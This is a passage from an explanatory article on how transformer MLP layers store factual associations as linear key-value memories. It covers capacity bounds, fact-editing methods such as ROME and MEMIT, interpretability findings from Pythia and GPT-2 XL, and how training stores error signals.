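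The three landmarks show how. Their keys have two entries each, so no matrix can recall all three cities exactly. If a nonlinear step turns each key (x, y) into (x², √2·xy, y²), the three new keys are linearly independent, and a matrix can recall every city exactly. The new keys also overlap less, because their dot product is the square of the old one. The overlaps of 0.6 and 0.8 become 0.36 and 0.64.

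Nichani and colleagues' theorem for MLPs uses higher powers. Their first matrix is random, and their output matrix adds up values multiplied by a polynomial of each hidden unit's input. With enough hidden units, the output for a key k is approximately

the sum over all stored pairs of (k_i · k)^p v_i,

where p is the degree of the polynomial. If p is 3, an overlap of 0.1 shrinks to 0.001. With m hidden units and d entries in the input, the MLP can store N pairs once md exceeds N times some power of ln N. When they trained MLPs in the same way as the linear memories, the number of pairs recalled also grew roughly in proportion to md.

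Dedicating hidden units to particular facts uses far more parameters. Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, build a memory for facts whose subjects, relations and answers have vectors at right angles to one another. It reserves three hidden units for each possible subject-answer pair, or three million units for 1,000 subjects and 1,000 answers. They chose this design because it is easy to analyse, and note that overlapping vectors would need far fewer parameters.

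Zhong and colleagues apply their noise ratio to the per-neuron reading, treating each row of W_in as a stored key. With a ReLU, the ratio falls from N/d to N/(2d), because units whose keys have a negative dot product with the input output zero. An exponential function, as in attention, would make the noise far smaller. They suggest that MLPs don't use one because noisier recall lets unrelated facts share the same weights, so more knowledge fits. As evidence, they cite an Anthropic experiment with an activation function that has an exponential part, which made hidden units easier to interpret but lowered accuracy on trivia questions. This fits their hypothesis, but changing the activation function also changes how a model trains, which could also have lowered accuracy.

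### Every MLP as an outer-product memory

The title *MLPs are Hebbians* refers to a theorem in which "Hebbian" means an outer-product memory. For any set of inputs to an MLP, let h_i be the hidden vector and y_i = W h_i the output for input i, and let C be the average of h_i h_iᵀ. The average of y_i h_iᵀ is then WC. If C has an inverse, multiplying WC on the right by C⁻¹ gives W, so the MLP is exactly an outer-product memory of its own outputs, with the whitened hidden vectors C⁻¹h_i as keys.

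Every matrix is a perfect memory of its own outputs, so the theorem doesn't show which facts training stored. Garcia and colleagues use it to guide design, because it reduces building a good MLP to finding hidden vectors with little overlap.

Their basic construction uses a gated MLP in which the nonlinearity is just the product of two projections:

1. Draw two random matrices A and G, each with m rows and d columns.
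2. For each stored input k_i, compute the hidden vector h_i = (A k_i) ⊙ (G k_i), scaled so that its length is about 1.
3. Add up the outer products v_i h_iᵀ to get the output matrix.

The dot product of two hidden vectors, averaged over the random choice of A and G, equals (k_i · k_j)². This square is about 1/d for random inputs of length 1. With m hidden units, the dot product also has a random error of about 1/√m, which is larger than 1/d unless m exceeds d². So at ordinary widths, the hidden vectors overlap about as much as random keys with m entries would.

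That gives a lower bound on the smallest margin among F stored facts:

smallest margin ≥ 1 − c √(F ln F / (md)),

where c is a constant. The 1 is the signal and the rest is interference. Since md is the number of entries in the output matrix, this is the same law as for a linear memory. In this construction, the nonlinearity supplies well-separated keys and the linear memory does the storing.

Garcia and colleagues also made two stronger versions. One whitens the hidden vectors, which turns the output matrix into a least-squares memory. The other fits A and G to the data by least squares, instead of choosing them at random, and then whitens the hidden vectors. To compare methods, they used random inputs and values with 64, 90 or 128 entries and searched for the narrowest MLP that recalled every fact. Nichani and colleagues' construction needed 10 to 104 times as many parameters as the fitted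 version, which in turn needed 6 to 10 times as many as MLPs trained by gradient descent. The construction therefore explains how storage can grow at the best possible rate, but trained MLPs store facts more compactly.

For vectors that aren't random, the bound multiplies the interference by three penalties. The first rises when hidden vectors crowd together, and the second rises when values do. The third rises when the facts that a query partly activates also have the values most easily confused with the right one. Capacity falls with the square of the product of these penalties, so if crowding doubles the interference, the MLP needs four times as many parameters to store the same facts.

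One test of the whitened version used vectors from Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The vectors were the inputs and outputs of the middle layer's MLP for 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. For sets of F input-output pairs, with F from 512 to 16,384, the number of parameters needed for 98% recall grew roughly as F log F, so the growth rate also holds for realistic vectors. The experiment tested constructed MLPs, though, and doesn't show how Qwen's own MLP stores anything.

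### Why a transformer needs wide margins

Inside a transformer, attention mixes in other tokens, so the MLP never receives exactly the stored input. A fact with a tiny positive margin is therefore recalled correctly from a clean input but not from a slightly noisy one.

Garcia and colleagues tested this with sequences that contain one key token among meaningless ones and end in a query token. The model has to find the key and return its value. They trained an attention layer to pick out the key, froze it, and then inserted MLPs of 16 different widths, each trained on the same 2,048 facts. On its own, an MLP recalled all its facts once its smallest margin was above zero, but the whole model became accurate only when the margins were clearly larger. The noise from attention grew with the number of meaningless tokens.

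The block as a whole can still provably store facts at the best possible rate, as long as the attention noise stays below the margin divided by a measure of how fast the MLP's output changes with its input.

To measure capacity inside a transformer, researchers trained attention around a frozen MLP holding one set of facts, then replaced the MLP with one holding a new set and trained nothing further. A model can pass this test only if it looks facts up in its MLP. Nichani and colleagues' construction needed 15 to 63 times as many parameters as the fitted version. The fitted version needed at most 3 times as many as MLPs trained by gradient descent.

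When they tested models only on the facts used in training, capacity was 2 to 8 times higher for most of the methods, apparently because attention had learned some of the facts. This agrees with a theorem by Nichani and colleagues that a one-layer transformer can store all its facts in either attention or the MLP, if that part has enough parameters. Counting the facts a model can recall therefore doesn't measure how many its MLPs store.

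### Swapping the whole memory

If a separate MLP holds all the facts, one way to edit the model is to build a new MLP from a corrected list. Garcia and colleagues tried this on a one-layer transformer with 16,384 book–author pairs. They changed the author in some pairs, trained a new MLP on the full corrected list, and replaced the old one with it.

The table compares this with three editors that changed only the old MLP's output matrix. It gives the percentage of correct answers for the edited facts and for facts meant to stay the same.

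| Method | 328 edits: edited | 328 edits: others | 1,638 edits: edited | 1,638 edits: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the MLP | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 89.6 | 98.1 | 48.2 | 76.6 |
| MEMIT | 64.3 | 99.0 | 0.4 | 99.5 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 0.9 | 83.4 | 0.1 |

The limit on exact recall explains much of this. The hidden vector has 512 entries, one for every 32 stored facts. A change to the output matrix can set at most 512 outputs exactly, fewer than a third of the 1,638 edits. The other facts' keys probably also span every direction, which leaves AlphaEdit none in which it can make edits without disturbing those facts. Swapping avoids the problem by retraining the first layer too, so the keys can change.

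The comparison is somewhat unfair to the editing methods, because swapping uses the complete list of facts, which nobody has for a pretrained language model. The transformer was also unusual in that each book title was a single token and there were no residual connections around attention and the MLP.

When trained with cross-entropy, an MLP of the same size gave the right author every time on its own, but only about 90% of the time inside the transformer. They therefore trained it to reproduce the full value vectors by minimising squared error. Here, at least, the rest of the model needed the MLP's output to do more than rank the right author first.

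### Bits per parameter

Measuring storage in bits lets us compare these memories with whole language models. Recalling N random pairs by top choice takes about N log₂ N bits. At the exact threshold, the best linear memory therefore stores 1/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.72 bits per matrix entry, and the outer-product memory stores 0.18. The best linear memory's figure is close to the 0.69 bits per switch that Willshaw calculated for a net of on/off switches.

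Capacities measured on transformers are mostly higher. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained language models on made-up facts and estimated that they store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, as *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) recounts. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

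Morris and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of random tokens, which contain no pattern to learn, so any success at predicting them has to come from memory. They measured how many bits a model had memorised by taking the total information in the data, which is known exactly for random tokens, and subtracting the bits needed to encode the data with the trained model's help. This number rose as they added data and then levelled off, and they took the highest value as the model's capacity. Capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision added only 9%.

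The result depends heavily on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed a similar procedure but had transformers memorise random labels, and found between 0.78 and 0.83 bits per parameter.

A figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is consistent with the linear memory's limit of 0.72. The theorems assume fixed, random keys and values, whereas training adjusts a transformer's token vectors. Morris and colleagues also count partial knowledge. For example, they count 8 bits if a model raises the probability of the right token from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 4, even if another token is still more likely. Their figure is an average over all the parameters, so we can't use it to tell how full any one output matrix is.

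If GPT-2 XL's output matrix held 2 bits per entry, it would have room for about a million pairs at 20 bits each, the same order of magnitude as the top-choice estimates. Whether training reaches that number depends partly on how often the model sees each fact. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a 2024 estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising all the facts in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

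## Where trained MLPs depart from a linear memory

The capacity results apply to a single matrix with fixed keys and values. In a real transformer, training changes the keys together with the matrix, many layers contribute to one answer, and nobody specifies the values. Some of these differences require only a small change to the linear memory model, but others make it hard to say what any one matrix stores.

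### Keys that training can change

Although W is linear, the MLP as a whole isn't linear in its input, and it couldn't look up names properly if it were. Suppose the input is the sum of one vector for a first name and one for a surname. Any linear function f then obeys

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan),

because both sides add up the same four names. If f raises the score for basketball by 1 for each of the two players on the left, it has to raise it by a total of 2 for the two names on the right. At least one of those names then gets basketball as strongly as a real player does.

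*Fact Finding* (2023), a series of posts by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tested this equation on the early MLPs of Pythia 2.8B. On a scale from 0%, where the equation holds exactly, to 100%, where the outputs have no such linear structure, most of the layers scored 60% to 70%. A linear map from the running vector to the MLP's output would therefore capture some of what these layers do with names, but probably less than half.

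The simplest amendment is to put a fixed nonlinear step before the linear memory, so that "Michael Jordan" gets its own key. Nichani and colleagues' construction does this with a random first matrix. But training also adjusts the first matrix, W_in, which changes what W has to store. For example, if W_in gave every landmark in Paris the same key, W would need only one pair, from that key to "Paris". The knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is one of those landmarks would be in W_in or in earlier layers.

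Trained models probably lie between this case and a memory with arbitrary keys. The Google DeepMind posts offer some evidence on how much of the answer a key already contains.

### Looking up an athlete's sport

To study how MLPs look up a single kind of fact, the team chose 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, and for whom Pythia gave the right sport a probability above 50%. Every prompt began with an example about golf to avoid favouring any of the three sports.

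Google DeepMind's researchers first stripped the model down to the parts that the task needs:

1. Attention in layers 0 and 1 copies the earlier parts of the name to its last token.
2. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 turn the combined name into a vector that contains the sport.
3. A few attention heads, which are units that work in parallel within an attention layer, copy the sport to the end of the prompt. The most important one is in layer 16.

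These simplifications reduced accuracy only slightly. When the team replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a linear readout built from that head's own weights, accuracy fell from 100% to 98%. With that readout in place, they also removed the golf example and all attention from layer 2 onwards. Accuracy still reached 94% with enough MLP layers, and was 85% when the lookup stopped after layer 6.

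The researchers knew where the lookup happened and how later layers read the result, but they couldn't explain how the five MLPs perform the lookup. They describe this more ambitious part of the project as mostly a failure.

One hypothesis was that single hidden units recognise whole names. A unit would respond to "Michael" and "Jordan" together, but not to either name alone, and would then output everything the model knows about him. Three results count against this:

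- Blocking the flow of information between MLPs hurt performance, especially when it came from layer 2, so later layers use what earlier ones compute.
- Units that feed the readout head got most of their name-specific signal from earlier layers. Their own nonlinearity supplied a median of about 23% of it.
- For nine facts about Michael Jordan, the units that mattered for one fact were mostly not the ones that mattered for another.

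The last result is less of a problem for the distributed reading, in which the whole hidden vector is the key. Removing one unit removes one column of W from the output. When the memory stores a huge number of pairs, each column is a sum of small contributions from them, so its effect on Jordan's sport is a poor predictor of its effect on his birthplace. If a single matrix in Pythia stored 100,000 subjects with random keys and two random attributes each, the expected correlation between a unit's effects on the two attributes of one subject would be only about 0.03, even though the same key retrieves both.

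The other hypothesis, "hash and lookup", is close to a linear memory with well-separated keys. The first few MLPs would give each name a distinctive vector, with little overlap between them, and the later ones would map these vectors to sports. In its pure form, the early layers would contain no information about sport and would treat known and unknown names alike. Neither prediction held. A linear classifier could partly recover the sport from the early layers, and its accuracy rose fairly smoothly across layers, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. MLP outputs were also longer for known names than for unknown combinations of the same first names and surnames.

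The keys in the later layers therefore already contain part of the answer. One unit in layer 5 both amplifies this existing answer and helps to find it. The unit responds more strongly to a random baseball player than to a random player of another sport about 89% of the time. When Google DeepMind's team fixed the unit at its average activation, the model's loss on baseball players rose from 0.167 to 0.284. Some of the unit's input is a "baseball" signal from earlier layers, but after the team removed that signal's directions from the unit's input weights, it still responded more strongly to the baseball player 83% of the time.

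A linear memory can include such a unit as a single association shared by many players, but it can't cleanly separate a key that identifies the athlete from a matrix that supplies the sport. The study also tests only one relation with three possible answers, and five MLPs with about 10,000 hidden units each could fit 1,500 such facts in many different ways.

### Facts spread over many layers

In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues had to restore the MLP outputs of ten neighbouring layers at once to recover an answer. By itself, this result is compatible with ten linear memories whose outputs add up. If each layer contributed equally to the 6.6-point effect, its share would be about 0.7 points, which is easy to miss.

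For each text, Meng and colleagues also looked for the run of ten MLP layers that best restored the right answer's probability. These runs restored it to 23.6% on average, compared with 27.0% in the undisturbed model. Runs centred on layer 17 at the subject's last token, which did best on average, restored it only to 15.0%. Different facts therefore seem to depend on different layers or tokens, although choosing the best of many noisy measurements also inflates the 23.6% figure.

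Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, found that the important MLPs start in earlier layers than the one ROME edits. They decoded the running vector at the subject's last token into its 50 highest-scoring words and measured what share of these, excluding common words, appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share approached 50% in the upper layers of GPT-2 XL. Deleting the outputs of ten successive early MLP layers reduced it by about 88% at layer 40, while deleting attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

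These deletions can't show whether the layers are ten independent memories or a chain in which each layer works on the results of the last. Google DeepMind's experiment on the paths between MLPs favours a chain, at least for athletes. A chain would require a larger change to the linear model, because the key in layer 6 would depend on the value from layer 5. MEMIT already allows for this dependence by recomputing the keys after editing each layer. But in a chain, the value that one layer should return depends on what all the others do, so it makes little sense to ask whether that layer alone is the least-squares memory of a list of facts.

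The roles of attention and MLPs also differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early MLPs are key in GPT-style models, but found that factual associations in Qwen-style models depend more on attention than on MLPs. IntAttn-Edit also gave attention more weight in Qwen than in Mistral, though still less than it gave the MLPs.

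This is evidence against treating MLPs as the only place where models store facts. Models could still use linear memories more generally, since attention also ends in an output matrix.

### Values that contain more than the answer

Because the relation usually comes after the subject, the subject's value should be a bundle of attributes. Geva and colleagues found such bundles in GPT-2 XL, where the top words for "Iron Man" included Marvel, Ultron, comics, armor and Stark. Not all of the associated words are true attributes. The list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included Thailand and Bangkok as well as Indonesia. The words also come from the whole running vector at layer 40, to which dozens of MLPs have contributed.

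One experiment tested when the model chooses from the bundle by preventing the prompt's last token from attending to certain earlier tokens over a range of layers. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers. The last token apparently receives information about the relation first and about the subject afterwards.

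Attention usually selects the answer. For 68.2% of about 1,200 prompts, the top word of at least one attention output at the last token was the model's final answer, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. When an attention output had the answer as its top word, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention wasn't simply copying the most prominent word.

A linear memory can store a subject's attributes together in one key-value pair if a separate mechanism selects the one needed. Links between subjects and answers in attention weights are harder to fit into this model. In 30.2% of the cases where attention produced the answer in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of some attention head alone linked one of the subject's tokens to that answer, ranking it among the top ten words. Some heads contained hundreds of such links.

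In Meng and colleagues' account, attention at this stage only copies what the MLPs have retrieved. Geva and colleagues' result suggests that some heads also store facts. Their test is approximate because it applies the heads' weights to plain token embeddings, but in the model those weights act on vectors that earlier layers have enriched. If the result is roughly right, even a perfect reading of every MLP would miss some of the facts the model stores about a subject.

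### Reading one attribute out of the bundle

Selection could still be a simple linear step. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested this with the readout that Sen Sharma and colleagues later applied to Mamba. For a relation such as "plays the instrument", they approximate everything the later layers do with the subject's vector s by

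output ≈ β W_r s + b_r.

The matrix W_r is the average, over eight example subjects, of the derivative of the model's final vector with respect to s. The vector b_r is a constant for the relation. The derivative tends to underestimate how much the output changes, and the factor β, which is 2.25 for GPT-J, corrects for this. Hernandez and colleagues attribute the underestimate to layer normalisation.

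Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, including 26 factual ones, and checked how often the readout's top word matched the model's. The two matched for a majority of subjects in 48% of the relations. For company chief executives, no linear method they tried matched GPT-J's answers more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J named the right person for 69 companies. The relations with the lowest match rates mostly have names of people or companies as answers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible names for a linear code at a single layer to represent.

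Where the readout works, the model also seems to use the information that the readout extracts. Hernandez and colleagues inverted the readout to find a change to the vector for Miles Davis that should turn "trumpet" into "guitar", and did the same for other subjects and relations. When they chose the layer and other settings that made these edits work best, the edits succeeded more often for relations that the readout matched better (a correlation of 0.84).

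The bundle can also contain a fact that the model doesn't output. In one test, each prompt stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the same sentence again. GPT-J ranked the true answer first in only 2% of 11,891 such prompts, while the linear readout, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked it first in 54%.

In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) investigated why some relations are so much easier to read than others. They repeated the test on OLMo-3-7B, a newer open model. The readout matched the model's answer for 87.5% of countries' capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. They then built a second readout from the neutral prompt "{} is known for", which doesn't specify a relation, and measured how highly it ranked the model's answers. Across 28 relations, this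 ranking correlated at 0.74 with the success of the relation-specific readout.

On this evidence, whether a relation is linear depends largely on how prominent the answer is in the subject's bundle. A country's vector strongly suggests its capital, but a person's vector seldom suggests their father's name. The correlation was weaker in the other six models, at 0.43 to 0.69. In Qwen3 8B, decoding the subject's vector directly with the model's output layer gave a better prediction (0.79), though that method also uses only the subject's vector. There are exceptions, such as a name's gender. It isn't what a person is chiefly known for, but the readout does well on it because there are only two possible answers.

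Rohweder and colleagues also swapped parts of the formula between relations. For 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city, they combined the constant for "capital" with the subject term, β W_r s, for "largest city". This gave the correct capital for 12 countries, as many as when both parts came from "capital", while the constant alone gave none.

This suggests that selection works partly by addition. Suppose the Space Needle's bundle gives a score of 1 to each of "Seattle", "1962" and "tower", and the words "is located in the city of" add 1 to every city. Seattle then scores 2, while Paris, "1962" and "tower" score 1, so the model can select Seattle without searching the bundle for a city. The experiment covers only 22 countries, and the unmodified readout is right for only 12 of them, but it shows how a linear memory could serve many relations with one value per subject.

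Interference also appears in these readouts. For the actor Barry Sobel, the neutral readout's top five words included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which Rohweder and colleagues attribute to associations with the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. They report that the last few tokens of a name seem to determine which person the model retrieves. A linear memory would produce the same error if the two men had similar keys.

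An MLP may also take part in recall without storing the facts itself. Rohweder and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Ravfogel and others of a one-layer model. In that model, each subject's token vector already contains a sum of its attributes, and a small MLP only selects the one that matches the relation. Large models probably don't work like this in their early layers, because their token vectors contain few attributes at the start. But a later MLP may well select from attributes that earlier MLPs have added.

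### Training stores errors

Gradient descent adds outer products to W, with error signals in place of values. Suppose the layer produces y = Wk_n for the n-th training input, and the loss is L. The derivative of L with respect to W is the derivative with respect to y, times k_nᵀ. A step with learning rate η therefore adds e_n k_nᵀ to W, where

e_n = −η × the derivative of L with respect to y.

After N steps, starting from W₀, the output for any key k is

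Wk = W₀k + the sum of (k_n · k) e_n.

In *Key-value memory in the brain*, Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025) review this result from *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* and write that linear layers "effectively memorize their experienced error patterns".

To see such an entry for the three landmarks, suppose W starts at zero, its outputs are the scores for Seattle, Paris and Rome, the loss is cross-entropy, and the learning rate is 1. Each city starts with a probability of one third, so the error signal for the Space Needle is (0.67, −0.33, −0.33). One step on all three landmarks together gives an outer-product memory with each key's three scores lowered by the same amount, which doesn't affect the probabilities.

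After that step, the Space Needle's key gives Seattle a probability of 0.49, Paris 0.33 and Rome 0.18. The next error signal is (0.51, −0.33, −0.18). It lowers Paris more than Rome because the Eiffel Tower's key overlaps with the Space Needle's and the Colosseum's doesn't. Lowering Paris corrects an error in the matrix's output at that step rather than storing an attribute of the Space Needle. As the probability of Seattle approaches 1, the error signals shrink towards zero and the matrix stores almost nothing more about the Space Needle.

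These steps are compatible with a least-squares memory. If the loss were the squared distance to a fixed value, they would lead to one through repeated corrections. Trained MLPs depart from such a memory because the next-token loss doesn't set a fixed value.

In simple cases, the loss implies a different kind of target. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, build an MLP by hand for text in which each token depends only on the one before. The value stored for a token combines the output vectors of every possible next token, each weighted by the logarithm of its probability, so it represents a whole distribution. Since the logarithm of a probability is never positive, this memory works only by lowering the scores of unlikely tokens.

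Real training complicates the sum in other ways. Each key in the sum is the hidden vector computed at that training step. W_in has changed since then, so the finished model may produce quite a different key for "Needle" from the ones in the sum. Every token in the training text adds a term, including commas. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent. The optimisers that usually train language models, such as Adam, rescale each entry of the matrix separately, so their steps are no longer exact outer products. Weight decay, which many training runs use, gradually shrinks the older terms.

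The weight matrix can still be modeled as a sum of outer products, but each product does not correspond to a single fact. If the matrix maps the Space Needle's key to "Seattle", that mapping is the combined result of many training updates, some of which came from text about other things.

### Attention comes first

Error signals can build up a memory for a name only if they reach the name's tokens. To study when this happens, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained 8-layer transformers on biographies of made-up people, each with a unique name and six attributes, such as birthplace and employer. They tested each person's facts in sentence patterns that the model hadn't seen for that person.

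The models first quickly learned how common each attribute value was overall. Their performance then plateaued, no better than that of an ideal model with no information about individuals. They began to connect people with their attributes only after this plateau, which lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people.

To find out what changes during the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues saved a model's attention patterns at various points in training. They then trained new models from scratch, each using one saved set of patterns throughout. Models given patterns from after the plateau had no plateau. Models given patterns from the first 500 or 1,000 steps learned more slowly than those given untrained patterns, apparently because attention early in training is stronger on the words for the attribute type than on the name.

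The proposed explanation is that the error signal from predicting a fact, such as a birthplace, can reach the name's tokens efficiently only once attention connects the two. Until then, it spreads over irrelevant tokens. A linear memory model that starts with a list of keys and values skips this stage. It can describe the third phase, when the MLPs accumulate associations, but not when the right corrections begin to arrive, which depends on the attention circuits.

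The trained models also gave confident but wrong answers about people they had never seen, and this began at the same time as they learned real facts. A linear memory would behave similarly, because it has no output that means "no entry". If the outer-product memory of the three landmarks receives an unknown key, (0.8, 0.6), it gives Seattle 0.80, Paris 0.96 and Rome 0.60. Paris scores highest, almost as high as it does for the Eiffel Tower. The transformers were less confident about unknown people than known ones, as expected if unknown names produce keys that match the stored ones less well.

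When Zucchet and colleagues continued training models on biographies of new people only, the models' knowledge of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Attention patterns hardly changed, and a small MLP without attention behaved much the same way on a toy recall task, so the damage was probably in the MLPs. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped the models recover but didn't prevent the initial drop.

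Interference can explain why new pairs damage old ones, but it doesn't obviously explain why the damage comes so early. The damage may come early because the first error signals have much in common. The model is overconfident about every new name, so the first corrections all lower its confidence and add up, as the shared part of the changes does in a long sequence of edits. To predict the collapse, a linear memory model therefore needs to include the error signals as well as the overlaps between keys.

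### Facts that run one way

Editing a fact in one direction, such as from a landmark to its city, leaves the reverse direction unchanged. The linear memory model predicts this, because a prompt about the city produces a different key from a prompt about the landmark.

An outer-product memory also holds the information needed for the reverse direction, which can be read out by multiplying its transpose by a value. With the Space Needle and the Eiffel Tower stored, Wᵀ times the value for Seattle gives (1, 0), the Space Needle's key. But a transformer multiplies by Wᵀ only during training, when it passes errors back through the layer, and uses only W when it generates text.

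The linear memory therefore needs no amendment here, except that the two directions count as two associations.
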